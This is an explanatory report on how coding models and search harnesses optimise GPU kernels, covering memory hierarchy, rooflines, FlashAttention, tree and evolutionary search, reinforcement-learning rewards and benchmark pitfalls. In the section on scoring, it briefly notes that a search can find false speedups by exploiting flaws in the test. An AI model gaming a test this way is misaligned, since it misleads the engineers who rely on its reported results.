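# AI-assisted optimisation of GPU kernels: what is routine, and why some of it is restricted

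## What is a GPU kernel, and why does its speed matter?

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip. Chips that specialise in the parallel arithmetic of machine learning are called accelerators. Running a large language model means running a long sequence of kernels, and their combined running time largely determines how much work a chip can do in a day. Until recently, specialists wrote the important kernels by hand over weeks or months. Coding models now do much of this work by changing a kernel, timing it and keeping the changes that make it faster. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits some of this work in its strongest systems.

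Faster kernels save money and electricity because the same chips do more work. Kernel speed also affects which research ideas get a fair trial. *KernelBench*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes an imaginary researcher whose new attention method could make language models 30% more efficient. The first version, in ordinary Python, is five times slower than the standard method, which has years of kernel work behind it. The researcher then spends weeks writing kernels before they can compare the two methods fairly.

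### How a GPU runs a kernel

*Programming Model*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide to its CUDA programming system, defines a kernel as a function that a program invokes on the GPU. The program starts on the computer's ordinary processor, which launches the kernel. A launch starts many threads, often millions, and each runs the same code on a different piece of the data. In a kernel that adds two lists of numbers, each thread uses built-in counters to find its position in the lists, reads the two numbers there and writes their sum.

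The GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, which move through the code in lockstep. If half of a warp's threads take one branch of an if-statement, the other half sit idle until those threads finish the branch. Warps belong to larger blocks, and each block runs on one streaming multiprocessor (SM), roughly equivalent to a CPU core. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 SMs and its successor, the B200, has 148, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers. Blocks may run in any order, so one block generally cannot wait for another's result. This lets the same kernel run on a GPU with one SM or a hundred, but it makes some computations awkward to split across blocks.

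Most of the difficulty in writing a fast kernel comes from managing memory. Each thread has a few registers, and each SM has a small shared memory that all the threads of a block can use. Further out, there is a cache for the whole chip, and then the GPU's main memory, which holds the model's weights and data. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the A100, the generation before the H100. Its main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2.0 TB a second. Its fast on-chip memory holds 192 KB for each of 108 SMs, about 20 MB in all, and delivers an estimated 19 TB a second. The on-chip memory is therefore about ten times as fast as main memory, but a few thousand times smaller. The hardware fills caches automatically, but the programmer decides what goes into shared memory and when.

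A GPU also performs matrix multiplication much faster than other arithmetic. Besides ordinary cores, each SM has matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, that multiply small tiles of two matrices in a single instruction. On an H100, the matrix units perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while NVIDIA's data sheet lists 67 trillion a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A computation that can't be expressed as a matrix multiplication can therefore use less than a tenth of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

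### The kernels inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that represent each token (a word or part of one) as a list of several thousand numbers and pass it through dozens of similar layers. In each layer, a normalisation kernel first rescales the list to keep its values in a standard range. Matrix multiplications with the model's learned weights then turn the list into three new ones, called the query, key and value. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, converts the resulting scores into fractions that add up to one, and uses those fractions to take a weighted average of the values. More matrix multiplications follow, and between them an activation applies a simple non-linear function to each number separately.

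Some models replace that last stage with a mixture of experts, a set of alternative weight blocks of which each token uses only a few. A routing kernel scores each token against the experts, picks the best few, and sorts the tokens so that each expert receives its own batch. Another step then puts the results back in order. When a model spans several chips, communication kernels carry partial results between them. For example, if two chips each hold half of a pair of matrices, each chip can multiply its own half, but the chips must then exchange the partial products and add them.

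Some of these kernels take much more time than others. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) profiled language models on A100s. Matrix multiplication and attention took 80% of the running time when a 14-billion-parameter model generated output, and 86% for a 70-billion-parameter model. In training the smaller model, they took 64%, and the optimizer step, which updates the weights, took another 18%. Normalisation, activations and similar small operations took between 9% and 17% in every case. The measurements come from one machine, so they leave out the traffic between machines in a large training run.

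### The roofline

A kernel's running time can't be shorter than either of two limits. One is the number of arithmetic operations divided by the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The other is the number of bytes the kernel moves to and from main memory divided by the memory's bandwidth. A good kernel loads the next piece of data while it computes on the previous one, so its running time comes close to the larger of the two limits.

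The ratio of operations to bytes is the kernel's arithmetic intensity. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, built a simple performance model on it, which ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, teaches in this form:

attainable rate = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Plotted against intensity, the bound rises and then runs flat, like a roof. The corner is where the two terms are equal, at an intensity equal to the peak rate divided by bandwidth. A kernel is memory-bound to the left of the corner and compute-bound to the right.

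For ordinary dense matrices, the H100's published peak compute speed has to be halved before it goes into the formula. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the matrix units, marked with an asterisk. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains that the chip reaches that number only with structured sparsity, a fixed pattern of zeros in the matrices that lets it skip half the work. The dense peak is about 989 trillion. Dividing that by the main memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second puts the corner at about 295 operations per byte.

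Most small operations fall far short of that. An activation on 16-bit numbers reads two bytes and writes two for each number. If it performs one operation per number, its intensity is 0.25 operations per byte. Memory limits it to 0.84 trillion operations a second, so even the ordinary cores, which can perform 67 trillion, are idle almost 99% of the time.

Matrix multiplication can land on either side. Multiplying a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix takes about 2BDF operations and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes at 16 bits, which gives an intensity of

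BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

For two square matrices with 8,192 rows each, this comes to about 2,700, so the multiplication is well within the compute-bound range. When B is small, the expression is roughly equal to B. In a language model, B is the number of tokens that the chip processes together. A model that writes one token at a time for one user has B = 1, and its matrix multiplications run at about 0.3% of the H100's peak, because the chip must fetch every weight from memory to use it once. This is a major reason providers process many users' requests in one batch.

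Real kernels run below the limit set by the roofline. How To Scale Your Model reports that H100s and B200s usually reach at most 80 to 85% of their advertised arithmetic rate. The roofline is useful for deciding how to speed up a kernel. Faster arithmetic doesn't help a memory-bound kernel, which speeds up only if it moves fewer bytes or uses more of the available bandwidth.

### Kernel fusion

The usual way to move fewer bytes is kernel fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel. For example, a model might multiply each number in a 16,384 × 8,192 array by a constant, add another constant and apply an activation. At two bytes per number, the array takes up about 0.27 GB, which is far too big to stay on the chip, so three separate kernels would each have to read the whole array from main memory and write it back. Those six passes move 1.6 GB. A fused kernel reads each number once,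 performs all three operations while the number is in a register, and writes the result, which moves only 0.54 GB. At the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB a second, the separate kernels need at least 0.48 ms in total and the fused kernel at least 0.16 ms.

The fused version is three times as fast with exactly the same arithmetic. Dao and colleagues point out that fusion helps less in training, because the kernel often still has to write the intermediate values to main memory for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights.

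### Where kernels get written

Programmers can write GPU code at several levels of abstraction, and CUDA is the lowest in common use. In its traditional form, the programmer writes C++ code for a single thread and decides how threads divide the data, what goes into shared memory and when threads wait for one another. Triton, a Python-based language from 2019, works with tiles, which are rectangular pieces of an array. The programmer states what happens to a tile, and the compiler distributes the work over the threads. NVIDIA has since added a tile mode to CUDA, but keeps the thread-level mode for algorithms that need finer control.

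Many programmers never write a kernel. Vendor libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS (matrix multiplication) and cuDNN (attention, convolutions and other network operations) supply ready-made kernels that the company's engineers have tuned for each chip. For operations these libraries don't cover, programmers can use torch.compile, the compiler in the machine-learning framework PyTorch. It takes a model written in ordinary Python, works out which operations it can fuse, and generates the kernels with little effort from the user.

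The convenient levels give up more or less speed depending on the skill and time of whoever would otherwise write the kernel by hand. Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compared several of these levels on three operations and four GPUs from two vendors. PyTorch's compiler performed consistently well and took the least labour. Helion, a tile language one step above Triton that searches for good settings automatically, ran layer normalisation on one data-centre GPU about 60% faster than hand-written Triton, though a full round of its searches took hours. The hand-written kernels were adapted from tutorial examples, which is where most engineers start. A kernel that an expert had spent a month on would have been much harder to beat.

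### FlashAttention, a redesign

The best-known case of such expert work is FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022. Attention on a text of N tokens first multiplies queries by keys to get an N × N table of scores, S = QKᵀ. It then applies softmax to each row, dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the row's exponentials, to get the weights P. Finally, it multiplies the weights by the values to get the output, O = PV. Standard implementations ran these steps as separate kernels and kept S and P in main memory. At 16,384 tokens, S alone takes 0.54 GB for each attention head, and a layer has many heads.

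Ordinary fusion fails here because softmax needs the total of a whole row before it can finish any entry, and a long row does not fit on the chip. *Sim-FA* (2026), a paper on simulating GPUs, gives this as the reason implementations conventionally wrote the scores to main memory.

FlashAttention processes each row block by block. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running total ℓ of e^(score − m), where subtracting m prevents overflow. When a new block contains a larger score m′, the kernel multiplies the old total by e^(m − m′) and adds the new block's exponentials; it rescales the partial output in the same way. For example, if a row has only two scores, 2 and 5, the total after the first score is 1. When the 5 arrives, the old total shrinks to e⁻³, about 0.05, and the new entry adds 1, giving 1.05, the same total as a single pass over the full row. The method is exact and never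 stores the N × N table in main memory. For the backward pass, the kernel recomputes the weights on the chip because that takes less time than fetching them.

On an A100, with a medium-sized GPT-2 model, the new kernel did 13% more arithmetic than the standard implementation (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion). But it moved only 4.4 GB of data to and from memory, compared with 40.3 GB, and ran in 7.3 ms instead of 41.7 ms.

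Simple tuning would not have led to this redesign. Varying block sizes, thread counts and loop orders in the three original kernels might have made each a little faster, but S and P would still have gone through main memory. Counting operations would have favoured the original kernels, because the new version does more arithmetic. The redesign depended on a piece of algebra about softmax and on seeing that the extra arithmetic took little time compared with memory traffic. Dao and colleagues describe both the block-by-block softmax and the recomputation as established techniques. Their contribution was to recognise that the two together would suit the GPU's memory.

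Experts have redone the kernel for each generation of chips since, and the resource that limits its speed has changed. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) observe in *FlashAttention-4* that a B200's matrix units do twice as much per clock cycle as an H100's, while the unit that computes exponentials is no faster. For one tile of 128 × 128 scores, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials in softmax now take 1,024 cycles each. They therefore computed some of the exponentials in software, with a short polynomial that runs on ordinary multiply-and-add units that would otherwise be mostly idle. Together with a new schedule that overlaps the two kinds of work, this brought the kernel to 71% of the chip's peak and made it up to 1.3 times as fast as the cuDNN version of the time. NVIDIA has since built many of the same techniques into cuDNN, which now runs at a similar speed, according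 to Tri Dao's blog post *FlashAttention-4*.

AI agents can now do this level of work too. In March 2026, Chen, Ye and colleagues reported in *AVO* that a coding agent at NVIDIA, working for seven days without human help, had produced attention kernels up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The agent's reference materials included FlashAttention-4's source code, so it was refining an expert design and didn't have to discover the block-by-block method itself.

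### Writing kernels and designing chips

Kernel optimisation takes the chip as fixed. It can bring performance closer to the chip's roofline, but raising the roofline requires a different chip. That is the separate work of accelerator design, where engineers decide how many matrix units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and how fast the connections are.

Both kinds of work have been applied to the exponential bottleneck. Zadouri and colleagues got around it in software on an existing chip. NVIDIA changed the hardware in the B300, a later version of the B200. *FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on another set of attention kernels, reports that each SM on the B300 computes 32 exponentials per clock cycle, compared with 16 on the B200. Software changes take far less time and money than hardware changes. A new kernel can be ready to test minutes after someone thinks of it, and a bad one costs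 almost nothing. Stanford CS149 (2025), a university course on parallel computing, puts the cost of designing, verifying and manufacturing a chip with a single fixed function at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

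## How does a coding model improve a kernel step by step?

A coding model's first attempt at a kernel is often wrong or slow, and much of the gain comes after it. *EGG* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared single attempts with full optimisation systems on KernelBench, the Stanford benchmark that asks for kernels to replace ordinary PyTorch code. On the benchmark's easiest level, which consists of single operations, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a correct kernel for 60% of the tasks. Its mean speedup was 0.90×, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch's own. CudaForge, an agent that tests and revises its kernels, solved every task with a mean speedup of 1.43×, and the paper's own system reached 1.83×.

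### The loop

Most systems follow some version of this procedure:

```
best = reference program, with its running time
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent    = select one of the kernels tried so far
    candidate = the model's proposed change to parent,
                given parent's code, errors and profiler report
    compile candidate      -> if it fails, save the error
    compare its outputs    -> if they differ from the
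      with the reference      reference's, save the mismatch
    time it over many runs
    profile it             -> what limits its speed?
    save candidate, time and profiler report
    if it is correct and faster than best: best = candidate
return best
```

The model only writes candidate kernels. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, compiles, tests and times them. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation strict by never letting its agents decide whether their own edits count as improvements. The profiler report describes how a kernel used the chip, including how much of the memory bandwidth it reached and what stalled its warps.

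Kernels suit this procedure unusually well. The score is the running time, and the reference program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to judge each result by hand. Che and Peng (2026) also note in *KernelBrain* that a harness can need only milliseconds to reject a kernel that crashes or gives wrong outputs, while confirming that a good one is really faster takes many timed runs.

The scoring has weak points, though. A test covers only the inputs it tries, and *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes its test as a filter, not a proof of correctness. Running times also vary. In the worst case that Che and Peng measured, a kernel's 99th-percentile run took 25% longer than its median run, enough to reverse the order of two candidates with similar speeds. Kundu and colleagues therefore accept a new kernel only if it beats the old one by a set margin. A search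 can also find false speedups by exploiting flaws in the test.

### One run, round by round

*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of KernelPro, an Amazon system, against a kernel that expert engineers had tuned by hand in Triton. The kernel is part of VeOmni, a production system for training mixture-of-experts models, and calculates how to adjust each expert's weights. It is hard to speed up because each expert receives a different number of tokens. KernelPro wrote a new version in CUDA for the H100.

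| Round | Main change | Speedup over the expert kernel | Running time (expert kernel = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First version for the matrix units | 0.07× | about 1,400 |
| 8 | Copies upcoming data into shared memory in the background | 0.78× | 128 |
| 14 | Rearranges data in shared memory to avoid conflicts between threads | 0.97× | 103 |
| 16 | Writes results in wider chunks | 1.15× | 87 |
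| 18 | New tile size and a four-stage loading pipeline | 1.23× | 81 |

The first eight rounds made the kernel eleven times as fast, and the next ten added another 58%. Each fix exposed another limit. Before the last change, profiling showed that the SMs were running only 18.8% of the warps they could hold, because each thread used 168 registers and the kernel needed a lot of shared memory. The new configuration used less of both, so more warps fitted.

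KernelPro also disassembles each compiled kernel to see which instructions it contains. In this run, 37 candidates compiled and ran but contained no matrix-unit instructions. Timing alone would have shown that they were slow, but not why.

Most of the progress can also come from one step. On a KernelBench task that combines a matrix multiplication with three smaller operations, KernelPro's speedup rose from 4.11× to 11.49× in round 13. It merged the remaining small operations into the multiplication and switched the inputs from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gai and colleagues attribute most of the jump to the lower precision. The next 27 rounds added only 5%, and 34 of the run's 41 rounds produced no valid kernel.

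### Choosing which kernel to change

Systems differ most in how they select the parent. The simplest rule is to change the fastest kernel so far, which gives a single chain of refinements. Kundu and colleagues ran such a chain for eight hours on one task, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100. They started with a textbook kernel that performed 4.6 trillion operations a second and took about 30 ms.

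Moving the work to the matrix units and loading data in the background raised the kernel's speed to 541 trillion operations per second. Assigning some warps to loading and others to arithmetic raised it to 617 trillion, and changes to how the kernel waits for data and writes its results raised it to 720 trillion. After 17 accepted changes, the kernel reached 766 trillion, with a run time of 0.18 ms. NVIDIA's cuBLAS reached 742 trillion in the same test. Some of the final gain came from caching data between repeated calls, so Kundu and colleagues do not claim that their kernel is faster than cuBLAS in general.

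The agent had a lot of help from a human-designed playbook, which listed the techniques in order, with their prerequisites and common failures, but not the finished code. A single sequence of changes works well when someone already knows which steps to take and in what order.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of kernels. The harness picks parents from it, prompts the model for variations, and keeps the ones that score well. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this method to algorithms in general, including kernels for Google's TPU chips. AVO, the NVIDIA system that improved on FlashAttention-4, uses a coding agent to produce the variations. A population makes the search less dependent on one design, but Che and Peng warn that repeatedly mutating a few leading kernels gives erratic results. Changing one line can alter how the compiler uses registers and shared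 memory, so variations of a fast kernel are often slow or broken.

Tree search records which kernel came from which and can return to any of them. KernelPro gives a correct kernel a reward equal to the natural logarithm of its speedup. A kernel with wrong outputs gets −2, and one that crashes or doesn't compile gets −3. Starting from the root of the tree, the search then follows the branch with the highest value of

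average reward + √2 × √(ln(parent's visits) / branch's visits)

The second term raises the value of branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the parent has 20 visits. One branch has 12 visits and an average reward of 0.69, equivalent to a 2× speedup, so its value is 1.40. Another has two visits and an average reward of 0, meaning no speedup, but its value is 1.73, so the search tries it next. To limit the search, KernelPro also caps the number of children a kernel can have and abandons a broken kernel after three failed repairs.

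Kernel Forge uses a similar rule based on running time. Brodsky and colleagues keep slower kernels in the tree because a later change may make one of them the fastest.

Several agents can also search at once. In the full version of KernelArc, each agent starts with its own set of strategies, such as fusion, memory access or lower precision. The agents share short notes on what worked, what failed and why. An agent that goes too long without an improvement must switch from small changes to a different algorithm, programming language or data layout. Kundu and colleagues tested this on a matrix multiplication from an attention layer, scored over 16 input sizes on a scale where 1 is the hardware limit. A single agent stalled at 0.441, while the group reached 0.546. NVIDIA's optimised baseline scored 0.500.

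KernelBrain instead cuts down on measurement. Che and Peng found that the fastest first-round candidate for one attention task was 31 times as fast as the slowest, so a rough timing is enough to discard many candidates. KernelBrain times every working candidate over four runs, the better ones over 16, and the finalists over 60 with a full profile. In one example, it started with 20 candidates and the original kernel. Sixteen of these passed the tests, seven went on to the second stage and three to the last. The winner ran 5.3 times as fast as the original kernel but was only about as fast as PyTorch.

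### Training a model to write kernels

All these systems can use a general-purpose model without further training, but developers can also train a model for the task by reinforcement learning. The model writes kernels, the harness scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Training for Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, ran over several turns, so it covered revising a kernel as well as writing one. CUDA Agent, from February 2026, applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a model that works as an agent.

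The difficulty is how to reward both correctness and speed. A model rewarded only for correct kernels tends to write cautious, slow ones. If speed counts for too much, the model takes risks and breaks the computation. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelZero*, count speed only when the model is already fairly reliable on a task. The model writes a group of kernels for the task. A wrong kernel earns 0, and a correct one earns

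reward = 1 + T × β × S

S is the kernel's place between the slowest correct kernel in the group (0) and the fastest (1), and β sets how much speed matters. T is 1 if at least half of the group is correct, and 0 otherwise. Training then favours kernels whose reward is above the group's average.

For example, if three of eight kernels are correct, each of the three gets a reward of 1 regardless of speed. If five are correct, with speedups of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, their rewards range from 1 to 1 + β, and the kernel with a speedup of 1.2 gets 1 + β/3. A correct kernel always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one, even if it is slower.

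KernelZero also trains a second model to write the practice tasks. The second model's reward is 1 − 2|c − 0.5|, where c is the share of kernels that the first model gets right. This reward is highest when the first model succeeds half the time, so the tasks become harder as the first model improves. Continuing to train the second model, instead of freezing it partway, raised first-attempt success on fused CUDA operations by 5.2 percentage points.

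Both models have only 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the kernel writer was also trained on 42,454 correct CUDA examples from a larger model. After reinforcement learning, it solved 75.8% of KernelBench's single-operation tasks in CUDA at the first attempt, within 0.6 points of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model released a year earlier. With ten attempts per task, it solved every task. These figures measure whether the kernels were correct, not how fast they ran.

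Search can improve the kernels that a trained model writes. *Kernel Foundry* (2026) started an evolutionary search from the kernels of AutoTriton, a model trained for Triton by reinforcement learning. The search raised the share of correct kernels from 92% to 97% and the average speedup from 0.95× to 1.08×. Starting from the weaker KernelLLM, it raised the share of correct kernels from 19% to 60%, a larger gain but still a worse result than with AutoTriton.

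### What the profiler, the search and the model contribute

Gai and colleagues tested whether profiler reports help Claude Sonnet 4.6 optimise kernels on 42 KernelBench tasks. With only compilation and correctness errors as feedback, the system reached a geometric mean speedup of 3.35× and beat PyTorch on 32 tasks. When the model also received about 50 raw profiler readings, the system beat PyTorch on 36 tasks, but the mean speedup fell to 1.77×. The model tried to improve readings that had little effect on running time. When KernelPro turned the readings into advice before giving them to the model, the mean speedup rose to 4.00× and the system beat PyTorch on all 42 tasks.

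The paper's headline gain of 125% compares the advice with the raw profiler readings. Compared with using no profiler, the gain is 19%, and the system beat PyTorch on ten more tasks. The advice comes from 15 small programs that encode engineers' rules of thumb, such as what to do when a kernel barely uses the matrix units. Most individual suggestions achieve little. Even the most reliable program, which detects kernels that have run out of registers, led to a gain of more than 1.5× only 18% of the time.

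Replacing the single chain with tree search raised the mean speedup from 3.65× to 4.60×. Tree search won on 29 tasks and the chain on eight. In the chain's largest win, it reached a 9.1× speedup while tree search reached 1.1×, so tree search can waste its budget on alternatives when the obvious approach is the right one.

Only comparisons within the same experiment mean much, because the same setup produced very different results across experiments. KernelPro with advice and a single chain averaged a 4.00× speedup in the profiler experiment and 3.65× in the search experiment, but 1.37× in a third experiment on the same tasks, which tested whether the model should choose its own profiling tools. The third experiment used ten runs per task and the others used 15, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap.

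The evidence for shared notes is weaker. In KernelPro, carrying notes from one round to the next raised the mean speedup from 1.72× to 1.82×, a difference that could easily be chance. Kundu and colleagues compared one agent with two agents sharing notes on an attention task, with 100 candidates in total per run. With unlimited notes, the pair's speedup was 2.04 times the single agent's, but each speedup was relative to that run's own starting kernel, and the pair's starting kernels were slower on average. The final running times were 0.0085 ms for the pair and 0.0132 ms for the single agent, a ratio of about 1.55. With five runs per group, the result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant at the usual threshold when one irregular run was left out. The test also changed the number of agents, the memory and access to each other's best kernels all at once, so it can't show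 which helped.

The choice of model mattered a great deal in the one direct comparison. Kundu and colleagues gave eight models the same matrix multiplication to optimise and the same playbook. Claude Opus 5 reached 766 trillion operations a second, Kimi K3 levelled off at about 718 trillion, and the other six stopped lower. Each model had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

### How long a run takes and what it costs

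KernelBrain's runs take up to 30 minutes per kernel on a single A100. Kundu and colleagues' optimisation of matrix multiplication took eight hours, and AVO's work on attention took seven days.

A published speedup can come from a large search. In its standard setting, KernelPro reports the speedup of the best candidate from 15 runs per task, each with 30 rounds and two candidates per round. That is up to 900 candidates for one kernel, or 225,000 for the 250 tasks in KernelBench.

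Model fees can be small compared with the cost of an engineer's time. In the matrix multiplication test, Kimi K3's kernel passed 700 trillion operations a second after a few dollars of model use. Opus 5 produced a faster kernel but cost the most of the eight models. Brodsky and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and found that spending rose sharply when they extended the search from 20 rounds to 50. Much of the extra money went on operations that take little of a model's running time, or for which PyTorch already used an excellent vendor kernel. They suggest spending more of the budget on operations that take a large share of the running time and stopping early where progress is poor.

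### Why a search may tune the wrong algorithm

A kernel is at a local optimum when every small change makes it slower, even though a very different kernel would be faster. Hill climbing tends to get stuck there because a new algorithm usually starts out untuned. Suppose a search has tuned a poor algorithm to 1.5×, and the first version of a better one runs at 0.75×. If the search keeps only improvements, it will discard the better algorithm before tuning it.

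In KernelPro's run on an image-recognition task, the first correct version of the kernel appeared in round 42, at 0.75×. It reached 2.79× just three rounds later, after the system fixed how the kernel read memory. On another task, the single chain stayed at 1.0× while tree search found a kernel at 8.0×.

Tree search can still get stuck on a slow design. After 50 rounds, Kernel Forge's attention kernel for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 ran at 0.021× PyTorch's speed, almost 50 times slower. Closing that gap probably takes a redesign like FlashAttention, which has to come from either the search itself or the model's existing knowledge.

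Che and Peng similarly concluded from their fastest kernels that the largest gains came from dividing up the work differently, for instance by splitting one long sum among many blocks instead of computing it in one.

Han and colleagues' system, EGG, therefore chooses the algorithm before any detailed tuning. It writes several starting kernels that use different methods. A convolution, for example, can run as nested loops or as a matrix multiplication. EGG improves the structure of each version, keeps the fastest, and then adjusts the distribution of work across the chip, the tile sizes and the memory access, in that order. It reached a speedup of 2.73× on KernelBench's fused operations. On whole models it reached 1.52×, not far above the 1.36× that PyTorch's compiler achieved without a language model. EGG can still choose the wrong algorithm, because it compares the algorithms before tuning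 them for the chip.

### When refinement fixes errors but not speed

*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated refinement produced more correct kernels but not faster ones. Over three rounds on 176 Triton tasks, GEAK, an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2, raised the share of correct kernels from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup fell from 1.58× to 1.44×.

The average fell because it now included kernels that became correct in the second round, which averaged 1.16×. Those that had been correct from the start still averaged 1.58×, no slower or faster than before. In one task, the first version failed to compile, the second gave wrong results, and the third was correct but 13 times slower than PyTorch. Wang and colleagues examined 352 edits and found many repairs but few attempts at optimisation. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark based on kernels in real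 AI frameworks, similarly reports that models usually keep an existing kernel correct when they modify it, but struggle to make it faster.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the feedback the model receives. An error message identifies a specific fault, but when a kernel is correct but slow, the feedback doesn't show what makes it slow. They conclude that more rounds would not reverse the decline.

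Refinement can make kernels faster if the harness selects for speed and has enough attempts to find faster ones. In Gai and colleagues' experiment, the version without a profiler received only error messages but still reached a 3.35× speedup. Its harness kept building on the fastest kernel and could try 900 candidates per task, while GEAK generated 12, four in each of three rounds. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole difference. *Kernel Foundry*'s search also improved correctness and speed together.

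## How are the speedups measured, and when are they false?

A speedup is the running time of an existing implementation, the baseline, divided by the running time of the new kernel. A slow baseline raises it just as a fast kernel does. Suppose a new kernel takes 2 ms on a task for which the chip's limits allow 1.2 ms:

| Baseline | Baseline's running time | New kernel's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Naive code, one simple kernel per operation | 20 ms | 10× |
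| Code from PyTorch's compiler | 3 ms | 1.5× |
| The vendor's library | 1.6 ms | 0.8× |

All three speedups are accurate. But the task would take 25% longer for a programmer who switched from the vendor's library to the new kernel.

### KernelBench

KernelBench, the best-known test, contains 250 tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, such as a convolution followed by a bias and an activation. Level 3 has 50 whole networks, from the image classifier AlexNet to a small GPT.

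Each task is a short PyTorch program with fixed input sizes. The model chooses which operations to rewrite and writes a replacement program. The test harness runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and accepts the replacement if the outputs agree within a tolerance of 0.01. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab chose a generous tolerance to allow lower precision and different algorithms, and fixed the input sizes because it wanted kernels that are easy to produce and specialised for one job.

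The benchmark's main measure is

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline) / (all tasks)

For example, if a model gets one of five tasks wrong and its other kernels have speedups of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.5, its fast_0 is 80%, its fast_1 is 40% and its fast_2 is 20%. Unlike an average over correct kernels, fast_p counts the failures, but it doesn't show how slow the slow kernels are. Many papers therefore add a geometric mean, in which a fourfold speedup and a fourfold slowdown cancel out, whereas the ordinary mean of those two results would be 2.1×.

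In the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's February 2025 paper on the benchmark, no model given one attempt per task matched PyTorch on 20% of the tasks overall. OpenAI's o1 had a fast_1 of 10%, 24% and 12% on the three levels, and DeepSeek R1 had 12%, 36% and 2%. Feedback from the compiler and profiler over several attempts raised the figures to as much as 43%, 72% and 18%. The compiled baseline was sometimes easier to beat. R1 was faster than PyTorch's compiler on 38% of level 1 tasks, compared with 12% for uncompiled PyTorch, because the compiler's overhead was large relative to such small operations.

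By May 2026, the best models wrote correct kernels for nearly every task, but their measured speedups depended heavily on one PyTorch setting. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five independent attempts at each task and kept the fastest correct kernel. Under the standard rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a geometric mean speedup of 1.43× over PyTorch. However, under those rules PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's ordinary cores. One line of code switches on TF32, a slightly less precise format that lets PyTorch use the GPU's much faster matrix units. A generated kernel that only called NVIDIA's library with TF32 on could therefore look far faster than PyTorch, although any PyTorch user could get the same speed by changing the setting.

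With TF32 on and stricter correctness tests, GPT-5.5's mean fell to 0.88×, and the model beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. The other six models averaged between 0.47× and 0.80×. On level 2, the new baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's result from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter tests lowered it by only another 0.03.

GPT-5.5 can still beat a well-configured PyTorch on some work. At 16-bit precision, where PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on level 2. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no feedback between attempts, so we can learn little from their results about systems that search. They also left out PyTorch's compiler, which also fuses operations and would probably have narrowed the lead on level 2.

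A stricter baseline is the kernel a company would actually replace, so *FastKernels* (2026) compares new kernels with the ones that leading inference frameworks ship.

### Scoring against the chip's limit

Any software baseline can be badly configured and changes with each release. Some newer benchmarks instead measure how close a kernel comes to the roofline limit. *SOLAR* (2026), which presents a tool for computing such limits from PyTorch code, puts PyTorch's average running time at 4.3 times the limit on KernelBench's level 1 and 54.6 times on level 3. After a 2× speedup, a typical level 3 task would still take about 27 times as long as the limit. The limit assumes ideal fusion, so real kernels won't reach it.

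NVIDIA uses this tool in SOL-ExecBench, where SOL stands for "speed of light", its engineers' term for the hardware limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 tasks from 124 AI models and set them for the B200. Most tasks come with about 16 different input sizes. A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores

(baseline time − limit) / ((kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit))

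A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With the compiler's 3 ms as the baseline, the 2 ms kernel above would score 1.8 / (0.8 + 1.8), or 0.69. With the vendor's 1.6 ms, it would score 0.33. The score therefore still depends on the baseline. NVIDIA keeps its baselines private and may replace them with faster ones.

Lin and colleagues tried the score on kernels from their own agents and found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its remaining distance from the hardware limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the hardware allowed.

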